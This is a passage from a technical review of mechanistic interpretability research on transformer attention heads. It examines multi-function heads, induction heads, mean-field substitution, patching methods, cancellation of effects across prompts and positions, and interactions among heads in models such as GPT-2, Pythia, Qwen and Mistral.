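Head 1.4 of a four-layer, attention-only transformer is one of the clearest cases, and Kadem and Zheng cite it in their review. In 2023, researchers studying the head sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mix of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of attention. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention, and left the other rows unclassified.

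The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens. Inactivity, meaning attention to the markers at the start and end of a text, was second, and unclassified rows were third. Many of the unclassified rows also followed a pattern. About 87% of rows that began at a line break followed by three or seven spaces were unclassified, and the researchers believed that most of these followed a rule of attending to an earlier line break with deeper indentation, which they had not defined in advance.

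They then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours and forced the head, at one position at a time, to attend only to the start-of-text marker. At the position where each behaviour occurs, the results were:

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first, before and after | Mean probability of the right token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Bigger indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
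| Fuzzy previous token | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions in these prompts had little effect. So the head does at least three things that the model relies on in at least some prompts. We can't tell from this experiment how often the model relies on them, because the researchers built the prompts from templates chosen to bring out each behaviour. Someone who averaged the head's attention over all 5,000 prompts would probably call it a previous-token head, which is right for the largest class of rows but wrong at most of those indented line breaks.

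### How many heads are like this

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to answer this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, drawn from a large learned set. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as "the next token is 'board', because it followed this word before". Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all twelve heads laid side by side. Each feature direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ therefore has a slice $\mathbf{d}_{i,k}$ for each head $k$, and the head's share of the feature is

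$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathbf{d}_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

For every head, the researchers read the ten features with the highest share. All ten were closely related in 14 heads but not in the other 130, so the paper estimates that about 90% of the heads have at least two jobs.

The estimate depends on what a human reader counts as unrelated. Kissane and colleagues say they may have missed a connection between some heads' features, and that ten related features don't prove a head has only one job. They checked one head, 10.2, without the autoencoder, using synthetic prompts for two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses. Removing 10.2 raised the loss on these prompts more than removing any other head in its layer.

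*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports a newer and larger count, covering all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B at 102,400 positions in four novels. Oskin sorted each head's attention into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. The shares exclude attention to "sinks", tokens such as the start-of-text marker where heads put their attention when nothing else matches. For the median head, the largest operation held only 23% of the remaining attention, and only one head put nearly all of it into a single operation. But when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, using the same attention weights, 191 heads put nearly all of it into the family for reading nearby tokens. The number of heads that count as specialised therefore depends on how finely the operations are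 divided.

Pooled shares also can't separate mixing from switching. A head with a 23% share might put 23% of its attention on that operation at every token, or all of its attention on it at 23% of tokens. An average is a fair description of the first head and a poor one of the second. The row-by-row sorting of head 1.4 shows that it often switches, whereas Oskin's shares are compatible with either. (Tests for telling one group of scores from several come later.)

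### Reading the patterns behind a high score

HeadVis, the tool from Luger and colleagues at Anthropic, is designed to let users go from a head's score to single cases. The user opens the passages on which a head with an extreme score is most active and reads where each token attends. The results differ among four heads from Claude Haiku 3.5.

Looking at what heads attend to across ordinary text works well for induction. Among heads with high induction scores, those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One middle-layer head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". It matches on the vowel sound, but then copies as any induction head does, raising the score of a line break.

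The second is an early-layer head that previous work had described as computing the width of a line of text. On ordinary text it attends from one line break to an earlier one, as expected, but it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning and from the last three digits of a year to its first digit. Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. All three sets split cleanly into the same three clusters. But the label "years" was too broad. When they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the example passages.

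For the third head, looking only at the tokens is misleading. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities are all in one country, when one of them is not. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In ordinary text, the head was much harder to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut that weight to 0.08. An earlier head had written information about Zambia into the position of "a", and the later head was responding to that information. Any score defined by which tokens attend to which would classify this attention as noise.

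The fourth head selects the answer in multiple-choice questions, although the passages where it is most active contain none. It attends to different things in a sentiment-labelling prompt and in a dialogue, but in each example Luger and colleagues examined, it copied whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Its activations formed one continuous cloud with no clusters. Their best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

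If they are right, one computation can produce attention patterns that look like several jobs. If some of GPT-2's heads work the same way, Kissane and colleagues' 90% would be an overestimate.

### Induction heads when there is more than one candidate

The standard induction test repeats a sequence of random tokens. Each token in the second copy has only one earlier occurrence and one successor to attend to, and at nearly every position the preceding tokens match too. Heads that differ in what they match on, or in how they choose between candidates, can therefore get similar scores.

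Kissane and colleagues measured the induction scores of heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small while varying how many tokens before the target matched. With a one-token match, head 5.5 scored about 0.7, while head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and rose above 0.7 only with longer matches. They then took real text with longer matches and replaced one token so that only a one-token match remained. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43.

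In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row, so that induction heads had several earlier repetitions to attend to. Among the induction heads in layer 15, one attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about equally to all of them. When they scrambled the word order of the third repetition, two heads nearly stopped attending to it. They also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in random order. One head at first spread its attention over all earlier versions and, after three repetitions, concentrated on those that matched the current one. The demonstration used only one phrase and one model, but a longer study followed.

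Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, selected induction heads with the standard score, then tested them on sequences in which the right successor depends on context. For example, the token c leads to a in the chunk "b c a" but to b in "c b a". As the sequence went on, some of the heads, mostly in later layers, came to attend to successors from the matching chunk, while others, in earlier layers, never did. The same difference appeared on 32 natural-language test cases, such as one that mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco and then ends on "San" in a context where only Antonio makes sense. A later-layer head attended more to "Antonio", while an early one attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco". Saanum and colleagues also found such adaptive induction heads in four other models.

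The attention patterns alone don't establish that these heads switch strategies. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can implement a single soft rule that weights every earlier place in the text exponentially by how far its context overlaps with the current one. If the attention weights are large, only the best match counts. If they are smaller, attention spreads over partial matches. A head following this kind of rule would attend evenly to seven identical repetitions but not to a scrambled one, without any change in what it computes.

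In Oskin's measurements on Mistral-7B, a token that follows a one-token match drew 1.7 times a head's usual attention at the same distance. The figure was 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a longer one. Because attention rises with match length, an average induction score reflects how long the matches in the test prompts happen to be more than it describes the head.

### Putting the average in the head's place

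A more direct way to find out whether an average describes attention is to substitute it and see how much worse the model predicts. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, do this with averages by token type, where a type is an entry in the model's vocabulary, such as "October". If no type occurs twice in the text, the procedure is:

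1. Run the model over about 2 million tokens of web text. For each head, record $W_{st}$, the mean attention that a token of type $s$ pays to type $t$ when $t$ is present, and $\mu_t$, the mean vector that tokens of type $t$ supply to the head.
2. For a new text $X$ ending in a token of type $s$, look up $W_{st}$ for the types that occur in $X$ and rescale these numbers to sum to one:

$$\hat A_{stX} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}} .$$

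3. Replace the head's real output $z$ with $\hat z = \sum_{t \in X} \hat A_{stX}\,\mu_t$, and do this for every head in the model.
4. Measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, in units called nats.
5. Treat the remainder, $z - \hat z$, as the part of the head's work that depends on this particular text.

The substitute depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. It covers the 1,000 most common token types, which make up about 65% of positions in the models used for the training experiments. The model keeps its own attention at all other positions.

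Those models were three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is an open model family with saved copies from throughout training. For roughly the first 100 training steps, the substitution raised the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, while the loss itself fell by more than three nats. The added loss grew sharply from about step 128 and kept growing through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form, and on to the end of training. The sharp growth began at the same point in all three sizes.

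The average matched heads' attention early in training because the heads were doing little that depended on context. At that stage, a head's attention varied across token types by a factor of only about 1.5, which is what random weights would give, and the learning was happening elsewhere in the network. By the end of training, the factor was above 20.

In fully trained models the cost depends heavily on the prompt. Adler and colleagues compared four classes, with 48 to 60 prompts each:

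| Prompts | Rise in loss, GPT-2 small | Rise in loss, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated random tokens (induction) | +9.19 | +14.01 |
| Five worked examples of a task, then a new case | +9.90 | +18.02 |
| Ordinary web text | +2.36 | +2.36 |
| Random tokens, nothing to predict from | −0.82 | +2.00 |

A rise of 2.36 nats in loss means that the probability of the right token typically falls to less than a tenth of its original value. The average is therefore a poor substitute even on ordinary text, and it fails almost completely on prompts whose answer has to come from the context. Adler and colleagues call the substitution harmless on random tokens, which is fair for GPT-2 but not for Gemma, where it raises the loss nearly as much as on web text. The experiment also replaces all heads at once, so errors can build up from layer to layer. A large rise in loss therefore doesn't show which heads'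 averages are poor substitutes, although a small rise would have shown that the averages were adequate together.

Adler and colleagues averaged each GPT-2 head's output for each token type over many texts, then ranked the heads by how much their actual output differed from that average. The top 20 of the 144 heads include three induction heads and five of the name movers and backup name movers from the IOI circuit. Several previous-token heads rank near the bottom.

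A previous-token head's low rank is easy to misread, because the prediction is bad on any single text. The head puts all its attention on one token, while the prediction spreads attention over every token present. Over many texts the errors cancel, because averaging over which token came before gives the statistics of word pairs, which $W_{st}$ already contains. The ranking finds heads whose *average* behaviour can't be predicted from the token types, so a head can score close to zero and still depart from the prediction on every prompt.

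### Simplified heads on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed how a milder simplification than averaging can fail on text unlike the text it was fitted to. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They reduced the keys and queries of the second-layer head to the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model diverged from it considerably.

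A simplified model can also lead researchers to overestimate the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the first experiment on models trained to predict Java code. The worst case was a head that behaves like an induction head. On words that had appeared earlier in the same function, simplifying this head left 75% of the model's correct predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. More deeply nested Java caused no noticeable drop, so unfamiliar input doesn't always expose the problem. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

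*Position* (2026) argues that an explanation checked only on the data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing the explanation on changed inputs where the proposed mechanism still applies but the shortcuts that could imitate it don't. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) applied a similar test to heads that appear to help a model distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. In a model with 410 million parameters, the heads' behaviour largely persisted when the word's position or part of speech changed. It was considerably more fragile in a model with 14 million parameters, which suggests that the smaller model's heads do something simpler that happens to help with ambiguous words.

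### Attention is not effect

Some averages describe single documents well. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) weighted each head's attention by the size of what it writes and computed the head's share of the model's total. Across 67 models, the ranking of heads by this share on a single document had an average correlation of 0.95 with the ranking averaged over the other documents. Maiorca and colleagues use the share to decide how much memory to give each head. But it measures only how much a head attends and writes, so a head could keep the same share while attending to the previous token in one document and completing repeated phrases in the next.

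The amount of attention is a poor guide to what a head contributes. About 60% of attention in Mistral-7B goes to sinks, which supply almost no content. Oskin found that spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off, at both layers tested. Attention on the sink keeps the head's output small, and moving it to other tokens adds noise.

The size of a head's departure from its average behavior is a poor measure of the departure's effect on the model's loss. Adler and colleagues found that GPT-2's heads departed from their predicted outputs by the same amount on ordinary web text as on random tokens (0.29 on a scale where 0 means the same direction). Yet replacing the heads' actual outputs with the predicted ones raised the loss by 2.36 nats on web text and lowered it by 0.82 nats on random tokens.

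Removing a head directly measures its effect, but not what it attends to. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, removing heads did about 30 times as much damage in the 14-million-parameter model as in the larger one, even though the smaller model's heads behaved less robustly. This may be because the smaller model has a sixteenth as many heads, so fewer remain to compensate for the loss. Kadem and Zheng also point out that removing a head with several functions disrupts them all at once, which shows that the head matters but not which function mattered.

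## Interventions measured prompt by prompt and position by position

Patching measures a head's effect directly and, before any averaging, gives a separate number for each prompt. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) plotted the full distribution of these numbers for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model, as it answered multiple-choice questions.

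They first computed how much each attention head and MLP layer contributed directly to the logit of the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts. MLP layers are a transformer's other main building block and process each position separately. Just 45 components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the positive contributions, and patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

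They then patched the 45 components one at a time, over 1,024 prompts. Each test used two questions with different right answers. They copied one component's activation from the first question into the model's run on the second, and measured how much the logit for the first question's answer rose relative to the average logit for A, B, C and D. A positive effect means that the component carries information about that answer.

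Head 30.26 had a median effect of zero but clearly affected the answer on some prompts. When B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 components had a negative effect. An average over all four letters can hide a reversal like this.

Lieberum and colleagues couldn't explain the result for B. They suspected that other components were compensating for the patched one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small, and they decided not to use the patching effects to shorten their list. The list of 45 is therefore based on average direct contributions, even though the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched.

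### The cancellation ratio

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, defined a number for how much a component's effects offset each other across prompts:

$$c_h = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_n e_h(x_n)\right|}{\sum_n \left|e_h(x_n)\right|}.$$

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects offset each other exactly. For example, effects of +2, +1, −1.5 and −0.5 add up to 1, and their sizes add up to 5, so the ratio is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The ratio equals twice the weaker sign's share of the total size. Here the negative effects make up 2 of the 5, or 40%.

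The ratio doesn't detect dilution. A head with an effect of +5 on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest has a ratio of 0, the same as a head with a small steady effect. A high ratio also doesn't always mean that a head has two opposing jobs. If a head's measured effects were only noise around zero, the ratio would be roughly $1 - 1/\sqrt{N}$ on $N$ prompts, or 0.91 on 120 prompts. The ratio is therefore worth interpreting only for components with sizeable effects, which is possible because Kramár and colleagues report it separately for components at different percentiles of total absolute effect.

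They computed it on the IOI task for models of several sizes, using one template and every way of assigning six names to three roles, which makes 120 pairs of prompts. They conclude that effects frequently cancel across the prompts, but they leave it to later work to measure how much damage this does. Since the prompts differed only in their names, differences in wording or sentence structure can't explain the opposite signs.

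One screening procedure ranks components by attribution scores, which are fast but imprecise, and then patches the highest-ranked ones to check. It averages the sizes of effects rather than the effects themselves, because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose a component's true effects on two prompts are +2.0 and −1.6, for an average of 0.2. If attribution underestimates the size of the first effect by 10% and overestimates the size of the second by 10%, the scores are +1.80 and −1.76, and the average falls to 0.02. The average size only falls from 1.80 to 1.78.

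Averaging the sizes of effects also raises the ranking of components whose average effect really is zero. This drawback is worth accepting for screening, because a component that doesn't belong on the list takes only a few extra patching runs to check, while one that the screening misses may never be patched.

Even on a single prompt, a head's direct effect on the output can partly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +2.00 and the indirect effect is −1.90, for a total of +0.10. If an attribution score overstates the indirect effect by 5%, as −1.995, the estimated total is +0.005, a twentieth of the true value.

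To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient calculation once for each layer, each time ignoring whatever passes through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. They examined the three MLP neurons whose scores this corrected most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, against a median of 0.77 for components with any direct effect, which fits the cancellation explanation well. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the error there, it must have been between indirect routes.

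### Adding up over positions

Automated methods for finding circuits usually score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another's input. An edge can act at every token position, but most methods sum its attribution scores across positions and then include it either at all of them or at none.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, tested how much this matters by adding up the same scores in two ways. If $g_e(x,i)$ is the score of edge $e$ at position $i$ of prompt $x$, the two totals are

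$$T_e^{\text{abs}} = \sum_x \sum_i |g_e(x,i)|, \qquad T_e^{\text{signed}} = \sum_x \Big|\sum_i g_e(x,i)\Big| .$$

The signed total adds the scores across positions within each prompt, so positive and negative scores can cancel, and then takes the absolute value before summing over prompts. Different prompts therefore can't cancel in either total, and any difference between the totals comes from cancellation within single prompts.

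For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the rankings from the two totals differed on 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%. The choice of prompts alone would cause some differences, so as a control, Haklay and colleagues compared rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data, which differed on only 3.9% of the top edges. The differences between the two totals were smaller for larger sets of edges but still well above the control, at 13.4% against 2.4% for the top 5% and 12.1% against 2.3% for the top 10%.

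They also describe the opposite error, in which an edge with a small effect at many positions outranks an edge with a large effect at one. Three invented edges show both errors:

| Edge | Scores at four positions | Sum of sizes | Size of signed sum | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing | +3, −3, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread out | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Concentrated | 0, 0, +3, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

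The signed sum moves the opposing edge from first place to last. Both sums rank the spread-out edge above the concentrated one, although the concentrated edge's effect is three times as large as the spread-out edge's at the position where the concentrated edge acts. Haklay and colleagues call this overestimation. They measured it by comparing the ranking by sum of sizes with a ranking by the largest size in each prompt. The two rankings differed on 17.5% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.6% in the control.

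Whether these are errors depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the researcher plans to patch an edge at all positions at once, a signed sum of zero may predict the effect well, and the spread-out edge may matter more than the concentrated one. The sums mislead someone who wants to know where an edge acts, or who takes a score near zero as evidence that the edge does nothing.

Haklay and colleagues score every edge separately at each position. This is harder for attention than for the rest of the model, because attention connects different positions. For each pair of positions, they replace one vector (the key or value at the earlier position, or the query at the later one), recompute the head's output, and multiply the change in output by the gradient.

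They tried this on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful. However, these prompts all have the same number of tokens, so each position plays the same role in every prompt.

To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on labels designed by people. But the method adds signed scores within each span and then averages them over prompts, so positive and negative scores can still cancel within a span or across prompts, though not between spans.

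Cancellation across positions isn't always as important as it seems to be on the IOI task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which includes a test on copying repeated text, only 7–13% of the total attribution cancelled when the scores were added over positions. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which left little elsewhere to offset it. (These percentages measure lost attribution and Haklay and colleagues' measure changed rankings, so one can't subtract one from the other.)

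Adding over positions is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does it for both heads and other components. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models (often used to generate images), uses a compromise that takes little compute. It selects features position by position and adds up their scores only afterwards. A feature that helps at one position and hurts at another still ends up with a small total, but it is included in the circuit.

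### When the effect depends on the other heads

Noising and denoising can give very different effects for the same head on the same pair of prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the difference using four runs. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt $r$ and the head's output comes from prompt $h$. With an original prompt $x$ and an altered prompt $x'$, the possibilities are:

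| | Head's output from $x$ | Head's output from $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on $x$ | $Y(x,x)$ | $Y(x,x')$ |
| Model runs on $x'$ | $Y(x',x)$ | $Y(x',x')$ |

Noising compares the two runs in the top row, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row:

$$e = Y(x,x) - Y(x,x'), \qquad p = Y(x',x) - Y(x',x').$$

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call $p$ the pure effect. Subtracting it from $e$ gives the interaction,

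$$I = e - p = Y(x,x) - Y(x,x') - Y(x',x) + Y(x',x'),$$

so that $e = p + I$. This is an identity, and it holds on every pair of prompts without any assumptions. The interaction is the amount by which the head's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the original prompt instead of the altered one. "Pure" is a slightly flattering name for $p$, which also depends on a context, namely the altered prompt.

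The interaction comes from the way later layers combine their inputs. Write $\delta_h$ for the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_r$ for the change in everything else that reaches the residual stream at that layer, and $\bar H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then

$$I = \delta_h^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_r .$$

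If later layers responded linearly, $\bar H$ would be zero and noising and denoising would agree. They also agree if the head's output, or everything around it, is the same on both prompts. Researchers compiled 129 small transformers from simple programs to test interpretability methods, and 99 of them had essentially no interactions. A method that works on those models may therefore fail on a trained one.

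GPT-2 small has plenty of interactions on the IOI task. These are averages over 1,000 pairs, in which the altered prompts have three unrelated names:

| Head | Role | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Effect (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
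| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads, but the interaction offsets almost 90% of it, and the head ranks only twelfth by noising. Head 9.6 drops from second by pure effect to 142nd by noising, because it helps by the first measure and hurts by the second.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. Head 5.5 helps the model detect that a name occurs twice, and the altered prompts contain no repeated name. Putting head 5.5's original output into a run on an altered prompt has almost no effect, because the other heads that use this information can't do so in that run. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads of the IOI circuit are among the top 26 heads by noising, but head 5.5 is the only one of them in the top 26 by denoising.

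### Removing several heads

To find out which other heads a head depends on, a researcher can remove them in groups. For two heads or groups $A$ and $B$,

$$e(A \text{ and } B) = e(A) + e(B) + X(A,B),$$

where $X(A,B)$ is the change in either one's effect once the other is gone. Removing here means patching in outputs from the altered prompt.

In the intact model, the backup head 11.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.36 on average. When the three name movers are removed, it raises the logit difference by 0.24. Someone who measured the head only in the intact model would correctly conclude that it is harmful there, but would miss this change. The effect of the negative name mover 10.7 also changes sign, from −1.25 to +0.27.

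These are averages too, and they don't show that head 11.2 switches on most prompts. The change in its effect has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation across pairs of about 0.71, calculated from the confidence interval that Vaidvanathan and colleagues report. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, this guarantees only that the change is positive on at least 41% of the pairs.

Removing heads in groups can also contradict their labels. Wang and colleagues had found that four backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers, which suggests that they take over when the name movers fail. But removing the name movers changes the effect of three of these heads (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) by at most 0.02. The fourth, 10.2, behaves more like a backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

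The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit depends on whether the 26-head circuit is intact. When it is, removing the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit has already been removed, removing them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. Removing all 144 heads therefore lowers the logit difference less (by 3.68) than removing only the circuit (4.75).

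Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report that removing everything did less damage than removing the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The reversal is therefore typical of single prompts, and a few extreme cases don't explain the average.

### Interaction and variation across prompts

An interaction is a difference between two states of the model on the same pair of prompts, so a head can have a large interaction without its effect varying across pairs. For example, noising might give 0.3 and denoising 2.6 on every pair. Conversely, if later layers responded linearly but the head wrote more on some prompts than on others, its effect would vary without any interaction.

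In practice, interactions between heads are connected to variation across prompts because each prompt puts the other heads in a different state. If a head matters only when the others haven't determined the answer, and they determine it on some prompts but not on others, the interaction will make the head's effect vary across prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest treating large interactions as a warning that conclusions about a head may depend on the prompt.

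Their published intervals make it possible to check how closely noising and denoising agree on individual pairs. For head 9.9, the intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.60 for the noising effect, 1.18 for the pure effect and 1.06 for the interaction. Since $I = e - p$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(I) = \operatorname{Var}(e) + \operatorname{Var}(p) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(e,p),$$

which gives a correlation of about 0.4 between the two effects. So noising and denoising disagree about more than the average importance of head 9.9. They also agree only loosely about *which prompts* it matters on.

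By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, the same numbers imply that head 9.9 has a positive pure effect, measured by denoising, on at least 83% of the pairs. The noising figures guarantee a positive effect on only 20% of the pairs for head 9.9, though the true share could be much higher, and on 80% for head 5.5. The published figures therefore show that head 5.5 helps on most prompts under noising and that head 9.9 does under denoising, but they don't establish this for head 9.9 under noising.

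Such wide spreads are normal in this circuit. For 22 of its 26 heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect is larger than the size of the mean. The intervals imply the same for the noising effects of at least 15 heads. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are still precise, and their narrow confidence intervals could easily make the effects look uniform.

Approximation errors can't explain this variation, because Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched every head exactly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts, and these effects also varied widely. They argue that researchers should treat a component's importance as a random variable rather than a fixed property.

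But some of the variation comes from the replacement, because each original prompt in these experiments has its own altered prompt. Méloux and colleagues point out that the score depends on both prompts.

Variation can also come from the choice of measure. Researchers often divide a circuit's score on a prompt by the full model's score, and this ratio can become very large when the model's score is small. If a circuit scores 0.3 and the model scores 0.1, the ratio is 3. If the circuit scores 5.2 and the model scores 5.0, the ratio is only 1.04, although the gap is 0.2 both times. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes the most extreme faithfulness scores on individual prompts mainly to this effect, and describes the variation as largely benign. The spreads for heads 9.9 and 5.5 don't have this problem because they were measured using differences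 in logits.

### Easy and hard questions

If a head's effect depends on the prompt, the heads that matter most on easy prompts may not be the ones that matter most on hard prompts. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) made this comparison for factual recall, using 493 prompts such as "The capital of France is". For each model, Venkatesh measured the effect of removing heads on all the facts the model knew, and then on the smaller set known to every model in the same family. The shared facts tend to be easier, because even the weakest model in the family knows them.

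When Venkatesh switched to the shared facts, the top head changed in two Pythia models. It went from a head in layer 12 to one in layer 23 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and from a head in layer 4 to one in layer 16 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen2.5 family, the top heads were the same for both sets of facts.

The number of heads that Venkatesh had to remove to cut accuracy by 80% shows the same contrast:

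| Model | Facts it knows | Shared facts | Shared facts as a percentage | Heads removed, all known facts | Heads removed, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 91 | 84 | 92% | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 265 | 84 | 32% | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 357 | 84 | 24% | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 230 | 86% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 230 | 77% | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 230 | 70% | 1 | 1 |

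Venkatesh attributes the difference to architecture. Pythia's heads each have their own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them. Most leading deployed models share keys and values in some way, so if this explanation is right, monitoring them by watching a few heads would be more promising.

The percentages in the table suggest a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The shared facts are a subset of the facts each model knows. For the Qwen models, they make up 70–86% of that set, so the "hard" and "easy" conditions consist mostly of the same prompts. For the two larger Pythia models, they make up a third or less. Pythia-160M has the old architecture but an overlap of 92%, and it needed 135 removals in both conditions, as would be expected if overlap were the explanation. A fairer test would compare the shared facts with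 only the unshared facts.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the stability of the Qwen heads. Removing one set of shared keys and values disables a group of six or seven heads at once, so a single removal in Qwen isn't comparable to a single removal in Pythia. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical group is in the first attention layer for both factual recall and the IOI task. This group may do early processing that the rest of the model needs, in which case it would rank as the most critical for almost any set of prompts. Venkatesh's figures for the smallest Qwen model also conflict, with one removal in the results table and eight in the text.

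Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and method as well as architecture. The Pythia results still show that a head ranked first on one set of facts can lose its place on an easier subset, even when the task and prompt format stay the same. But both rankings are averages, so they don't show whether the top head on hard facts matters for every hard fact or only some.

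### What patching leaves open

Any patching effect depends on the particular replacement used. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the altered IOI prompt had the same names swapped around, and 0.51 when it had three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

Swapped names make the two prompts more similar, which makes the two methods agree partly by hiding heads that the model relies on. The agreement therefore doesn't make swapped names the better choice. Noising ranks induction head 5.5 second with unrelated names, but leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26 with swapped names. These heads work almost entirely through interactions, which shrink when the two prompts are similar.

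No replacement is neutral, because the choice of altered prompt determines what the researcher is testing, such as which name repeats or whether any name repeats at all. Two careful studies of the same head on the same original prompts can therefore get different numbers by using different altered prompts, and both can be correct.

Heads can also have nearly the same average effect for different reasons. Noising gives an average effect on the IOI task of 0.378 for the name mover 10.0 and 0.380 for the induction head 5.9. Head 10.0 raises the logit of "Mary" at the last position, while head 5.9 helps to signal the repeated name at the second "John".

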